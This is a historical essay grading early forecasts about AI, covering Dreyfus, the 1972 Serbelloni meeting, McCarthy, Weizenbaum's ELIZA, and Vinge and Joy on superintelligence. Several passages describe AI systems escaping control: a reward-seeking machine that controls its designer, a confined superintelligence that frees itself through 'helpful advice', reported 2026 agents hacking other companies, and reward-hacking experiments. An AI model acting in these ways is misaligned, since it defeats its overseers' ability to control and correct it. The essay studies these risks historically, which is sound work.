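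The defence therefore works only for a narrower claim, that hand-written rules would not be enough for open-ended problems. That was a valuable structural forecast, and it was right. But a reader deciding in 1965 whether to fund the field would have taken the paper to mean that AI on digital computers must fail, which the narrower claim does not imply. The same distinction between a method reaching its limits and a goal being unachievable matters for the forecasts of the 2020s that AI had peaked.

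| Claim | Grade, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Simon: a computer will prove an important new theorem by 1967 | Mistaken |
| Minsky: the problem of AI will be substantially solved within a generation of 1967 | Mistaken |
| Dreyfus: the AI methods of the 1960s are close to their limits | Borne out |
| Dreyfus: digital computers cannot handle natural language and other open-ended problems | Mistaken |
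| Dreyfus: digital computers will make little headway in chess and advanced mathematics | Mistaken |
| Papert: AI research is not stagnating in 1968 | Partly borne out |
| Papert: much larger computers may do what those of the 1960s could not | Borne out |
| Lighthill: general systems that learn and use a large body of knowledge will not arrive before 2000 | Borne out |
| Lighthill: AI will break up into separate applied fields | Partly borne out |

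### Why the funder listened to Lighthill

AI researchers rejected both warnings, although Michie and McCarthy were more polite about Lighthill's than Papert had been about Dreyfus's, which compared the researchers' life's work to alchemy. The people who acted on Lighthill's verdict were at the research council, which was considering an expensive funding request and now had a reason to refuse it. This difference in audience explains the two receptions better than Lighthill's chair at Cambridge or Dreyfus's being a philosopher.

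Lighthill also had the advantage of writing after seven more years of disappointing results, and he claimed less, since he made no prediction about the next century. An American case suggests that the extra years were not essential. In 1966, a year after Dreyfus's paper, an official advisory committee reported that there was no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Dreyfus had used the same failure as evidence, but he had not been asked to advise on funding.

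The treatment of Dreyfus fits the strong form of the filtering claim better than the treatment of Wiener or Good. Researchers with a stake in AI dismissed his accurate structural forecast about the field, and some outsiders, such as Pierce, had judged its prospects better than the insiders. But Papert also dismissed the mistaken half of Dreyfus's case in the same memo, and for better reasons. The research council was also an institution, yet it accepted a largely accurate forecast that suited it.

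It is hard to say whether a neutral reader in 1965 could have separated the two halves. Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have believed Simon and Minsky after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, and that after more than 40 hours he would probably have come to share Shannon and Pierce's doubts. He made that guess in 2016, knowing how the next fifty years had gone.

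## The 1972 Serbelloni meeting, where AI researchers listed the risks and postponed action

In June 1972, ten men met for five days at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss what intelligent machines might do to society. All but one worked in AI research or in the computer and electronics industry. They drew up a list of dangers, several of which have since appeared. They then signed a conclusion that recommended no action and said machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

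Historians mostly overlooked the meeting. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed it from the archives of the Rockefeller Foundation, which hosted it, and of Donald Michie, who organised it. She shows that John McCarthy attended, although the historian of AI Margaret Boden, in the only earlier account Powell found, wrote that he refused because he thought it was too soon to speculate.

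### Who came and what they read

Michie ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh. He had worked at Bletchley Park during the war with I. J. Good, a close friend. Arranging the meeting took him nearly two years of letters. He had first planned a title about the "social responsibility" of people who worked on machine intelligence, but the final title was about the "social implications" of their research. This changed the topic from what researchers ought to do to the effects of their machines, which could include benefits.

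McCarthy and Cordell Green came from Stanford. (Powell places McCarthy at MIT, but in *Robots* that February, McCarthy gave his post as director of Stanford's AI laboratory.) Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. The other academics were Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University. Seymour Papert, who had written the rebuttal to Dreyfus, was on Michie's list but could not come. The one outsider was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject, whom Michie called the "lay assessor".

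Michie invited no philosopher, historian or political scientist. William Olson, who ran the villa, wrote afterwards that the group "badly needed" such people "in addition to computerologists". Michie's wife, Jean Hayes Michie, was a psychologist at Strathclyde University. Michie insisted that she was a full member of the conference, but Olson classed her with the other wives as "non-conferees". Green left her out of his outline of the discussions, so her contribution is unknown.

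The papers Michie circulated were mostly by his friends and colleagues. He sent out Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, two technical papers that did not mention society, and an article by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, whose later book several attendees attacked. Wiener's 1960 article was not among the papers.

Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped Michie found the Edinburgh department and had since left, wrote the paper that best matched the first title. He argued that important effects of a technology often have origins that nobody notices. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where people fell ill. He also argued that nobody could decide whether to have a machine judge by measuring its results, because the question was moral. Gregory did not go to Lake Como. Michie gave those who did a questionnaire that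 asked, among other things, how many years away intelligent machines were.

### The risks on the list

Green's outline, which nobody published, lists the dangers the group discussed:

- people losing freedom as they hand decisions over to machines
- "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems"
- autonomous networks that run cities and disregard human values
- "aids for political megalomaniacs"
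- "democratic tyranny" through better means of detecting, persuading and coercing people
- cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence

The group also discussed people merging with intelligent computers to form "mixed societies", but could not agree whether this would be good or bad.

Michie explained the loss of control more fully in *Nature* the following February. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) describes how ordinary computing, without any AI, would gradually link a city's telephones, electricity, traffic, police, banks and hospitals into one system. Later, engineers would probably add programs that planned and made decisions, taken from work on robots for space and the oceans. City dwellers could then come to depend on a system that nobody fully understood or controlled. In this account, people lose control because they can't follow what the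 whole system is doing, even though each addition is useful and no machine has to turn against them.

The proposed remedies were mostly technical and included procedures for auditing programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems. Green's outline suggests that the state guard against megalomaniacs by monitoring and controlling access to large databases, but this would not work if a megalomaniac already ran the state.

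In *Nature*, Michie described the danger to cities and several benefits, such as hobbyists being able to publish their own writing and computer aids for composers. He did not mention the megalomaniacs, the coercion or the international competition. This more political half of the list stayed in the archives.

### McCarthy's letter to Michie

On 21 April, seven weeks before the meeting, McCarthy wrote to Michie to explain the position he would take. The letter has eleven numbered points and is the clearest surviving case for waiting.

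McCarthy began by granting most of what Good had claimed. He thought it was probably possible to write programs "more intelligent than humans in every way", but that nobody could say when, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing and might need a Newton or an Einstein. It could take five years or five hundred. McCarthy often repeated this range, and the earliest use Muehlhauser (2016) could find for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* was from 1977. The letter shows that McCarthy was already using it in 1972, while some of his colleagues were still reluctant to give up their early optimism.

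His third point was that robots and people would not live as equals for long, because once a program matched a person, the next generation of computer would make it much more intelligent. This argument reaches the same conclusion as Good's but requires only better hardware, not machines that design machines. It assumes that running a program on a faster computer would improve its thinking as well as speed it up.

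McCarthy then explained why he was not alarmed. He argued that robots would not come to want freedom or power, because somebody would have to go to the trouble of programming human motives into them. It would be easier and more useful to build programs that showed people how to reach their goals within given constraints. He thought people could also devise adequate safeguards, and that AI would help them understand the consequences of a policy better than they already did. He saw the largest unknown as whether people would still want to do anything once they had discovered everything there was to know.

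The seventh and eighth points are the most important. McCarthy wrote that a lot depended on how AI came about. He favoured first understanding intelligence and then programming it, and thought this approach most likely to succeed. The alternative was a system that improved itself in ways its makers did not understand, which he thought might be dangerous. A machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button might do so more easily "by controlling him than by catering to his whims". But existing attempts of this kind were too primitive to do any harm.

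McCarthy argued that policy could wait because, by the time people understood human-level AI well enough to build it, they would know much more about the effects of each policy and could also ask the machine. He considered the idea that scientists should refuse AI's help, as mountaineers refuse to take a helicopter to the summit, but rejected it because too many urgent problems needed solving. He expected the cruder AI of the near future to matter less than home computer terminals. He ended by doubting whether the conference was worth holding: "We may just waste each other's time".

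The machine with the reward button is a counterexample to what McCarthy had said about power. Nobody has programmed it to want power, and it has no human motives, but it takes control of its designer because that is the easiest way to get the button pressed. McCarthy didn't remark on this, perhaps because he didn't expect the line of research behind the machine to get far.

McCarthy's case for waiting has the same weakness. It works if people understand machine intelligence before they build it. If a system improves itself in ways nobody follows, people may have the machine before they understand it, and the moment McCarthy wanted to wait for never comes. Arthur Samuel had reassured himself with the same assumption ten years earlier. McCarthy at least stated the condition under which it would fail, and the field later met that condition by training neural networks automatically. Asking the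 machine about policy is circular in the same way as Good's proviso that the machine be docile.

### The survey of 67 computer scientists

Michie gave the group his questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. It also asked whether machine intelligence would enhance human culture or make it atrophy, and how large the risk was of an "ultimate 'take-over'". He later reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post Stuart wrote on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, lists how many people chose each answer to the timing question.

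| Time until machines with adult human intelligence | Answers |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

That makes 27 per cent within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 41 per cent later, though Muehlhauser gives the last figure as 42. The people who said 20 years or less were clearly wrong. Those who said 50 years were also wrong, but by much less, because by 2022 language models were only a few years from proving famous theorems. The largest group was right that it would take more than 50 years.

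These answers are cautious for a field known for optimism. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer, fifty years, is longer than in almost all later surveys. Stuart's post suggests this is because people who choose to publish forecasts expect AI sooner than colleagues who only give forecasts when asked. If so, Simon's and Minsky's boasts are a poor guide to what ordinary AI researchers believed.

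About half of those who answered called the risk of a takeover "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Most respondents also thought that machine intelligence would enhance human culture. Michie did not publish the answers in a form that shows whether many of the people who worried about a takeover shared this view, or whether they were mostly the minority who were pessimistic about culture too.

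Michie also gave no numbers for the survey's takeover question and did not say how many people skipped it. If those who found it silly were more likely to skip it, "about half" overstates how many were worried. Nobody defined a takeover or said how probable a substantial risk was, so one person might have meant 2 per cent and another 40. Grace notes that there seem to have been only five possible answers on timing, which would have left someone who expected AI in 35 years to choose between 20 and 50. Muehlhauser adds that nobody seems to have asked how confident the respondents were.

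AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that the *Nature* article barely describes the poll's method and does not make clear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Powell found Michie's questionnaire in the Rockefeller archive, which makes it very likely that he did. How Michie chose the 67 respondents is still unknown.

Even with these gaps, the survey shows that at least a substantial minority of AI researchers at the time did not think a takeover was nonsense.

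### Powell's explanation

Powell calls the claim that it was too early to speculate "disingenuous". She attributes it to threats to the researchers' funding and to their confidence that AI would solve the problems it caused.

The evidence about funding relates to Michie. In April 1971 he described the conference to the foundation as entirely about threats, such as unemployment and military dangers. By the time the conference met, its terms of reference also covered good applications, and Green's outline has about as many benefits as risks. In between, he had learned that Lighthill was reviewing British AI and was unlikely to be kind to Michie's department. Powell suggests that this made Michie keener to show the benefits of machine intelligence, which seems plausible.

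Fear for their funding is a less convincing explanation of why the group decided to wait. Lighthill was advising a British research council, while most of the people at the meeting worked for American universities or for Xerox, IBM and Mitsubishi. American government money for basic research was also getting scarcer, but Powell offers no evidence that this influenced any particular guest. Michie had the most to lose from Lighthill's report, so he should have been the quietest if fear for funding had kept people quiet, but he was the one who kept trying to continue the discussion.

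Confidence in AI explains more. McCarthy expressed it in his letter, and Green's outline proposes that computers could help check new policies before anyone adopted them. Powell says only further research could show how the two motives combined in each person.

"Disingenuous" may also be too harsh. Powell takes the phrase "too early to speculate" from Boden, though she corrects Boden's account of McCarthy's absence. McCarthy speculated freely in his letter and said that policy could wait, and the two are compatible. Balfour and Olson recorded doubts about whether the time was right for such an exercise, but Balfour was a banker with no AI funding to protect.

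### Was it reasonable to wait?

The researchers' decision to postpone action has a good defence in how little machines could do in 1972. Michie's *Nature* article reports that robots at Edinburgh could stack rings on pegs, and that one at Stanford could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws, working by touch. Any rules for AI drafted that year would have been written for programs built on formal logic, which are not the programs that now cause concern, and might well have been useless by the time anyone needed them.

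In *The Real Computer Revolution*, a talk written by February 1980, McCarthy complained that Michie and Edward Fredkin of MIT "beat the drum" about the social importance of AI and held conferences on "what if". He thought such conferences might be worse than useless. He asked his audience to imagine somebody demanding the presidential candidates' positions on artificial intelligence. The candidates would say "huh?" and hand the question to an underling, who would write whatever suited the party. The result might be a very silly law, and computer scientists would spend all their time explaining why it was harmful, as biologists already had to do with genetic engineering. McCarthy declined to discuss the social effects of human-level AI, saying that he did not know enough and that almost everyone else knew even less.

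This is a reasonable argument against passing laws in 1972, but a much weaker one against holding another meeting. The group had suggested research on how to audit programs and understand complex systems, which needed no legislation and would have been useful whichever kind of AI arrived. Starting such research early matters because nobody knows how long it will take.

McCarthy's own dates also weaken his case for waiting. Waiting does no harm if AI is five hundred years away, but if it might be only five, waiting is safe only if people keep checking how close it is and know what to look for. He had named a fairly good warning sign, a self-improving system that was no longer primitive, but he didn't propose anyone to watch for it. The group signed an even vaguer conclusion, that machine intelligence had yet to be "developed to any significant degree", and nobody defined a significant degree.

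If someone dismisses a warning and later events prove him wrong, critics can hold the dismissal against him. Someone who agrees with the warning but postpones action avoids this, and unless he says what would make him act, he can go on agreeing indefinitely without acting.

### Michie's attempts at a second meeting

Michie asked for £4,000 to spend two years studying the subject with the same group and some more expert witnesses. He admitted that the meeting had treated educational and political questions "superficially". Balfour advised him against the plan because there "seemed rather little support" among the others.

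He then tried to bring the group together on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time failed to find enough money or participants. By then he was writing about the subject mostly to Balfour, the one member with no background in AI. He invited Michael Hurst, an Oxford historian, and Shirley Williams, a minister in Britain's Labour government. He also separated the plan from his regular workshops on machine intelligence, partly because their participants were not interested.

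Michie raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and sometime before 1984 he proposed an Edinburgh undergraduate course that would include it. The only preliminary reading he set was *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973). Firschein, Fischler and two colleagues, from Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, had asked AI researchers what they expected, much as Michie had, and reported a strong mood of optimism.

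Michie was a senior figure in the field who had already published on the risks in *Nature*, and nobody seems to have stopped him from talking about them. His colleagues had agreed that the subject could wait, so they had no reason to travel to Greece.

### How the list stands in 2026

Powell thinks the group identified risks "with significant accuracy". She mentions algorithms that help courts predict which offenders will reoffend, the international contest over AI, and researchers' current efforts to explain programs that nobody understands.

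The loss of control has also begun to happen, though not in the way Michie expected. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes OpenAI's report in late July that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had broken into four other companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had broken into one. These were failures of particular agents, and no city yet depends on a network that it can't switch off.

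The list was right about competition between countries. *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?* (Oliver, 2026) complains that industry leaders accept that the threat is real but argue for racing ahead in case China gets there first. But expecting countries to compete over an important technology took little foresight during the Cold War, so this item deserves less credit than the one about systems that nobody understands.

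| Claim | Grade, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The group: people will lose control of systems too complex to understand | Partly borne out |
| The group: people will lose freedom as decisions pass to machines | Partly borne out |
| The group: autonomous networks that run cities will disregard human values | Unresolved |
| The group: there will be cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence | Borne out |
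| McCarthy: a machine built to seek reward may control the person who gives it | Partly borne out |
| McCarthy: robots will not seek power unless somebody programs human motives into them | Unresolved |
| McCarthy: AI will most likely come from people understanding intelligence first | Mistaken |

McCarthy's reward button gets a middle grade because experiments on reward hacking show that models now sometimes pursue a score against their developers' wishes, but the experiments do not show a model controlling a developer to get that score. The items about megalomaniacs and coercion have no grade because their only claim is that machines would be useful to such people, which is true of almost any powerful technology.

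Powell doubts that technical expertise had anything to do with the accurate predictions, because the harms came from neural networks and the group worked on a different kind of program. This objection is fair for the items about politics but less fair to McCarthy, who predicted that the danger would come from a method he did not use and explained how it would.

### Insiders who made the forecast themselves

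This case counts against the strong form of the filtering claim, which says that researchers' positions lead them to screen out forecasts of how their field could go wrong. These researchers held posts at leading universities and companies, and their work depended on the field's reputation. They still wrote down a largely accurate structural forecast of how it could go wrong, and nobody from outside had to persuade them.

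The weak form fits much better, since the researchers did under-react. Their positions may still have mattered, but at a later stage than the filtering claim supposes. People who already believe a risk is real can have many reasons to postpone dealing with it, and a stake in the field may be one of them. More evidence that the risk was real would not have helped Michie much, because his colleagues had already listed it.

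## Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason, 1976

The papers Michie sent to his guests at Lake Como included one by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Four years later Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which argued that people would trust computers with too much, and that some tasks should never go to a computer, however good it became. His forecasts have held up well. AI researchers attacked the book fiercely, but mostly for its morals, politics and treatment of them.

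### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum's worry began with a program of his own. ELIZA, which Weizenbaum (1966) described in *ELIZA*, let people type sentences into a computer and get replies in English. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by handing their own statements back to them. It worked like this:

1. The program looked up each word of the sentence in a list of keywords. The longest list anyone had tried held about 50.
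2. If it found several keywords, it used the one with the highest rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I", because people who say "everybody" usually have someone in mind.
3. It cut the sentence up with a template. "It seems that you hate me" became "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
4. It dropped the first piece, swapped the pronouns and added a stock opening, which gave "What makes you think I hate you".

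The program would have handled any other words between "you" and "me" in the same way. If it found no keyword, it typed something like "Please go on", or returned to an earlier remark containing the word "my". Weizenbaum wrote that, apart from a few such remarks, it threw away everything people told it.

ELIZA's original code turned up among Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes typing in about 2,600 lines of it, including the supporting functions, and getting the program to hold conversations again in December 2024.

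Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient supplies the understanding, and the program only has to avoid replies that undermine it. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum set out to study this habit of interpretation, not to build a chatbot.

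Weizenbaum had already written in his 1966 paper on ELIZA that people who make important decisions from a computer's output must judge whether to believe it, much as ELIZA's users did, and that "a certain danger lurks there."

### The secretary and the psychiatrists

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months. She asked to try it, and after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024, *Weizenbaum's secretary*).

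The story doesn't show that she was deluded, since someone typing about her private life may not want her employer reading over her shoulder, whatever she thinks of the machine. The famous published conversation, in which a young woman tells ELIZA about her boyfriend and her father, is also poor evidence of how people behaved. Berry and Ciston found several versions of it in the archives, some edited by hand, and think Weizenbaum probably drew on more than one conversation.

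Weizenbaum recalled in a 1972 interview that many psychiatrists in the Cambridge area were "instant converts" who urged him to develop the program for treatment, while a group at Massachusetts General Hospital was more cautious. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist, wrote with two colleagues in 1966 that a computer might handle several hundred patients an hour. The astronomer Carl Sagan also liked the idea of cheap automated therapy. Weizenbaum was appalled that a therapist could think a program this simple might do any part of his job.

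### Forecasts and moral judgements in the book

The book makes three structural forecasts. The first is that people will become attached to machines that only seem to understand them. The second is that institutions will depend on programs nobody understands. *The Limits of Computation* describes how this happens: people bring in a system to aid their judgement, it outgrows their understanding, and by then they can't do without it. The third is that if speech recognition ever works, governments and other large organisations will use it to listen in on people.

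Weizenbaum cared most about a moral claim, that computers should not decide certain matters even if they could. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do*, a lecture on the book, gives law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as his examples. John McCarthy had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum thought the question itself was wrong, because a judge's authority over another person should rest on sharing a human life with that person. His claim therefore does not depend on whether a computer could sentence people more fairly than a judge.

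### The reviews and Weizenbaum's replies

McCarthy's review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent", but it made two good arguments. If a program cured people, he wrote, using it as a therapist would be moral, so opponents should say whom it would harm. He also feared moralising that was "both vehement and vague". Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, and a censor could stretch that word to cover almost anything.

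McCarthy also attributed the book to "new left" ideology and warned readers that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, called such tactics "simply indecent". Citing page numbers, he complained that McCarthy had misrepresented him as saying computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum had written that he saw no limit to the intelligence a computer might reach, but that it would always be alien to some human concerns because a computer does not grow up as a person does.

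Weizenbaum responded to the case for computer therapy by saying that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that the harm done by a cure matters. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. Researchers could look for this harm by asking patients, but Weizenbaum offered no evidence of it. He also said that he could not see how such a system could cure anyone in a full enough sense of the word, and no trial could count against this claim when "cure" is defined that way.

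The best critic was Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist at Stanford. Lederberg (1976) found much of the book well reasoned, but objected that its prophecy that no machine would ever emulate human imagination to any significant degree was mostly a repeated statement of faith. He thought such talk could do damage. In his view, biologists who believed that the core of heredity was beyond chemistry had helped delay the discovery of DNA's structure, which turned out to be remarkably simple. Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, worried that seeing people as machines would make it acceptable to treat them as machines. Lederberg replied that the worst tyrants, including the Nazis, had firmly believed in a special vital spirit and thought their own people had more of it.

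Benjamin Kuipers, then a doctoral student at MIT, thought that the book's personal attacks on AI researchers hid some important concerns. Michie wrote that anyone who believed in reason and technology would react against Weizenbaum's "demagogy". People with no stake in AI have also complained that the book is inconsistent. Sarasin (2022), rereading it from outside computer science, found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory.

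The critics objected much less to the forecasts. Lederberg agreed that machines able to interpret speech might make large-scale wiretapping "irresistible". He also agreed that people should not trust a complex program just because clever people had designed it, and he wanted each one tested by experience. In 1972 Michie's own group had included on its list the loss of control over systems too complex to understand. McCarthy did attack the passage on speech, but for suggesting that the Defense Department paid for the research in order to tap telephones. Weizenbaum denied having said so. He had written that the sponsor wanted an automated battlefield, and that snooping would follow once the technology existed.

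The book's reception doesn't seem to fit the strong form of the filtering claim. People with posts in AI rejected the book, but mostly for its moral arguments, and those who discussed its forecasts in detail tended to accept them. The book's tone made this easy to miss. McCarthy's review, for example, covered the new left much more than the question of whether people would confide in machines.

### What the dismissal cost him

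Weizenbaum had tenure and kept his job after the book was published. When ben-Aaron (1985) interviewed him for *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, in MIT's student newspaper, he was still a professor there and the book was a best-seller. He retired in 1988, at about 65.

Weizenbaum's opponents did not keep his answers out of print either. An AI newsletter carried his reply to McCarthy, and by September 1976 Stanford's computer scientists were planning to issue it with several reviews. Weizenbaum (1976) believed that his comments were part of the reason Lederberg had revised his review. Lederberg (1976) said he had changed one sentence. Some readers took Weizenbaum's side. A letter to *Physics Today*, *Book-review complaint* (1977), called the book "profound and seminal" and objected to McCarthy as its reviewer.

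The consequences for Weizenbaum were mostly social. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* describes him as lonely among colleagues, who once called him a "carbon-based chauvinist". He seems to have enjoyed some of it, telling the *New York Times* in 1977, "I have pronounced heresy and I am a heretic". He was less alone than this suggests, since, as Powell argues, Michie and others were raising similar questions. He also stayed friends with Edward Feigenbaum, a leading AI researcher at Stanford. When Weizenbaum quarrelled in print with Feigenbaum and McCorduck over his review of a later book of theirs, he still described Feigenbaum as a friend of more than two decades.

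All this shows what dissent cost a tenured professor. A junior researcher who wrote the same book might have paid much more.

### Attachment to chatbots

Weizenbaum's first forecast now has far better evidence than one anecdote about a secretary. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many people found warm, with a newer one. Users knew that GPT-4o was a program, as the secretary had known of hers, but so many protested, some of them describing the loss of a friend, that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

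That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people using ChatGPT in a given week, or more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company chose its own definition of attachment, so the true number could be quite different.

It is harder to establish whether the attachment does harm. Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the participants decided how much to use it, and lonely people may have talked to it more. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that a conversation with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as one with a person. Both results could be true if chatbots relieve loneliness for a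 few hours but heavy use does not reduce it over a month.

Courts have heard the most serious allegations against chatbots but have not decided whether they are true. Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old brought a similar suit against OpenAI, which denies responsibility.

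Later evidence partly supports the psychiatrists who dismayed Weizenbaum. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. Depressed participants' symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than in a waiting-list group. Participants also rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. The attachment that alarmed Weizenbaum may help the treatment work. However, the trial had only 210 participants, and staff monitored the conversations so that they could step in, which would be difficult if the program treated several hundred patients an hour.

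Unlike ELIZA, which relied on 50 keywords, today's chatbots can follow a long story, remember it and point out a contradiction. That is some of what people mean by understanding, so the difference matters to Weizenbaum's argument. Confiding in a chatbot may be unwise, but it is a smaller mistake than confiding in ELIZA.

### Automated decisions and listening machines

Between 1999 and 2015 the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its faulty accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. The first report of the public inquiry, in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result, and that the Post Office had kept insisting Horizon's data were accurate. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise. This trust in the computer is very close to the credulity Weizenbaum described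 in 1966, although some engineers knew of Horizon's errors, so the program was not beyond everyone's understanding.

Language models fit his forecast more closely. Nobody wrote the rules they follow, and their makers often can't explain a particular answer, yet companies and governments rely on them.

Neither example supports Weizenbaum's moral claim, which is about programs that work. The Horizon scandal is a reason to check software and to let defendants challenge it, but someone willing to accept an accurate machine judge could agree with the entire inquiry report.

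Weizenbaum was right that speech recognition would be used for surveillance, though he was wrong about its price. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by The Intercept in 2015 showed that the US National Security Agency had been turning recorded calls into searchable text for about a decade. In December 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that Securus, which runs telephone services for American prisons, had trained an AI model on years of inmates' calls and was testing it to detect planned crimes.

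But Weizenbaum had expected a listening machine to be too expensive even for a large hospital, according to the summary of the passage in the University of St Andrews' *And finally …*. Speech recognition now comes free with a telephone. Deaf people use it to read what others are saying, people who can't type use it to write, and hospitals use it to draft doctors' notes. In a trial by Lukac and colleagues (2025) with 238 doctors, one such product cut the time spent on notes by roughly a tenth, while another made no clear difference. Lederberg had foreseen this sort of benefit in 1976, when he suggested that the technology could free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words. The low price has also made eavesdropping affordable for organisations much smaller than the governments Weizenbaum had in mind.

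| Claim | Grade, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Weizenbaum: people will become attached to machines that only seem to understand them | Borne out |
| Weizenbaum: institutions will depend on programs that nobody fully understands | Borne out |
| Weizenbaum: large organisations will use speech recognition for surveillance | Borne out |
| Weizenbaum: speech recognition will be too expensive for ordinary users | Mistaken |
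| Weizenbaum: patients treated by machines will come to see themselves as objects | Unresolved |
| Colby: computers can treat large numbers of psychiatric patients | Partly borne out |
| Weizenbaum: computers should never make certain decisions, even if they could | No grade, because it is a moral judgement |

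## Warnings about superintelligence from Vinge to Bostrom, 1993 to 2016

From the 1990s a few writers, most of them outside AI research, returned to I. J. Good's question of what would happen once machines were more intelligent than people. In 1993 the mathematician Vernor Vinge gave a range of dates for when this would happen, and in 2014 Oxford University Press published the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. Many leading AI researchers replied that the danger was unlikely or very far off. The writers were wrong about a good deal, including several dates and the kind of machine to expect, but some of the behaviour they described has since appeared in tests.

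### Vinge's date range

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He first wrote about superhuman intelligence in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his own list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later, at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

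The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also said that if he was wrong, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the design of ever more complicated chips. Clock speeds did stop rising around 2005, but chips kept getting more powerful in other ways.

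Vinge expected the arrival of superintelligence to surprise even the people who caused it, and imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". He thought human extinction was one possible result.

The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge thought confinement would fail. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every half-minute of theirs, and could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. The masters could refuse any advice they didn't fully understand, but then they would have little use for the prisoner. Vinge thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competition would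 favour machines without them. He also expected laws to fail, since a country that banned such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

### Joy's essay and the reply from Xerox

In April 2000 *Wired*, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology, published a long warning by Bill Joy. Joy had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and, as Karin (2000) noted, had co-chaired the president's advisory committee on information technology.

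Joy's worry began in 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil and then read part of Kurzweil's next book. One passage described people becoming so dependent on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) describes Joy showing the passage to friends and watching their reactions when they learned who had written it. Armstrong and colleagues later suggested imagining the Unabomber as an author, whereas Joy was responding to a passage Kaczynski had actually written. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but still saw some merit in his reasoning.

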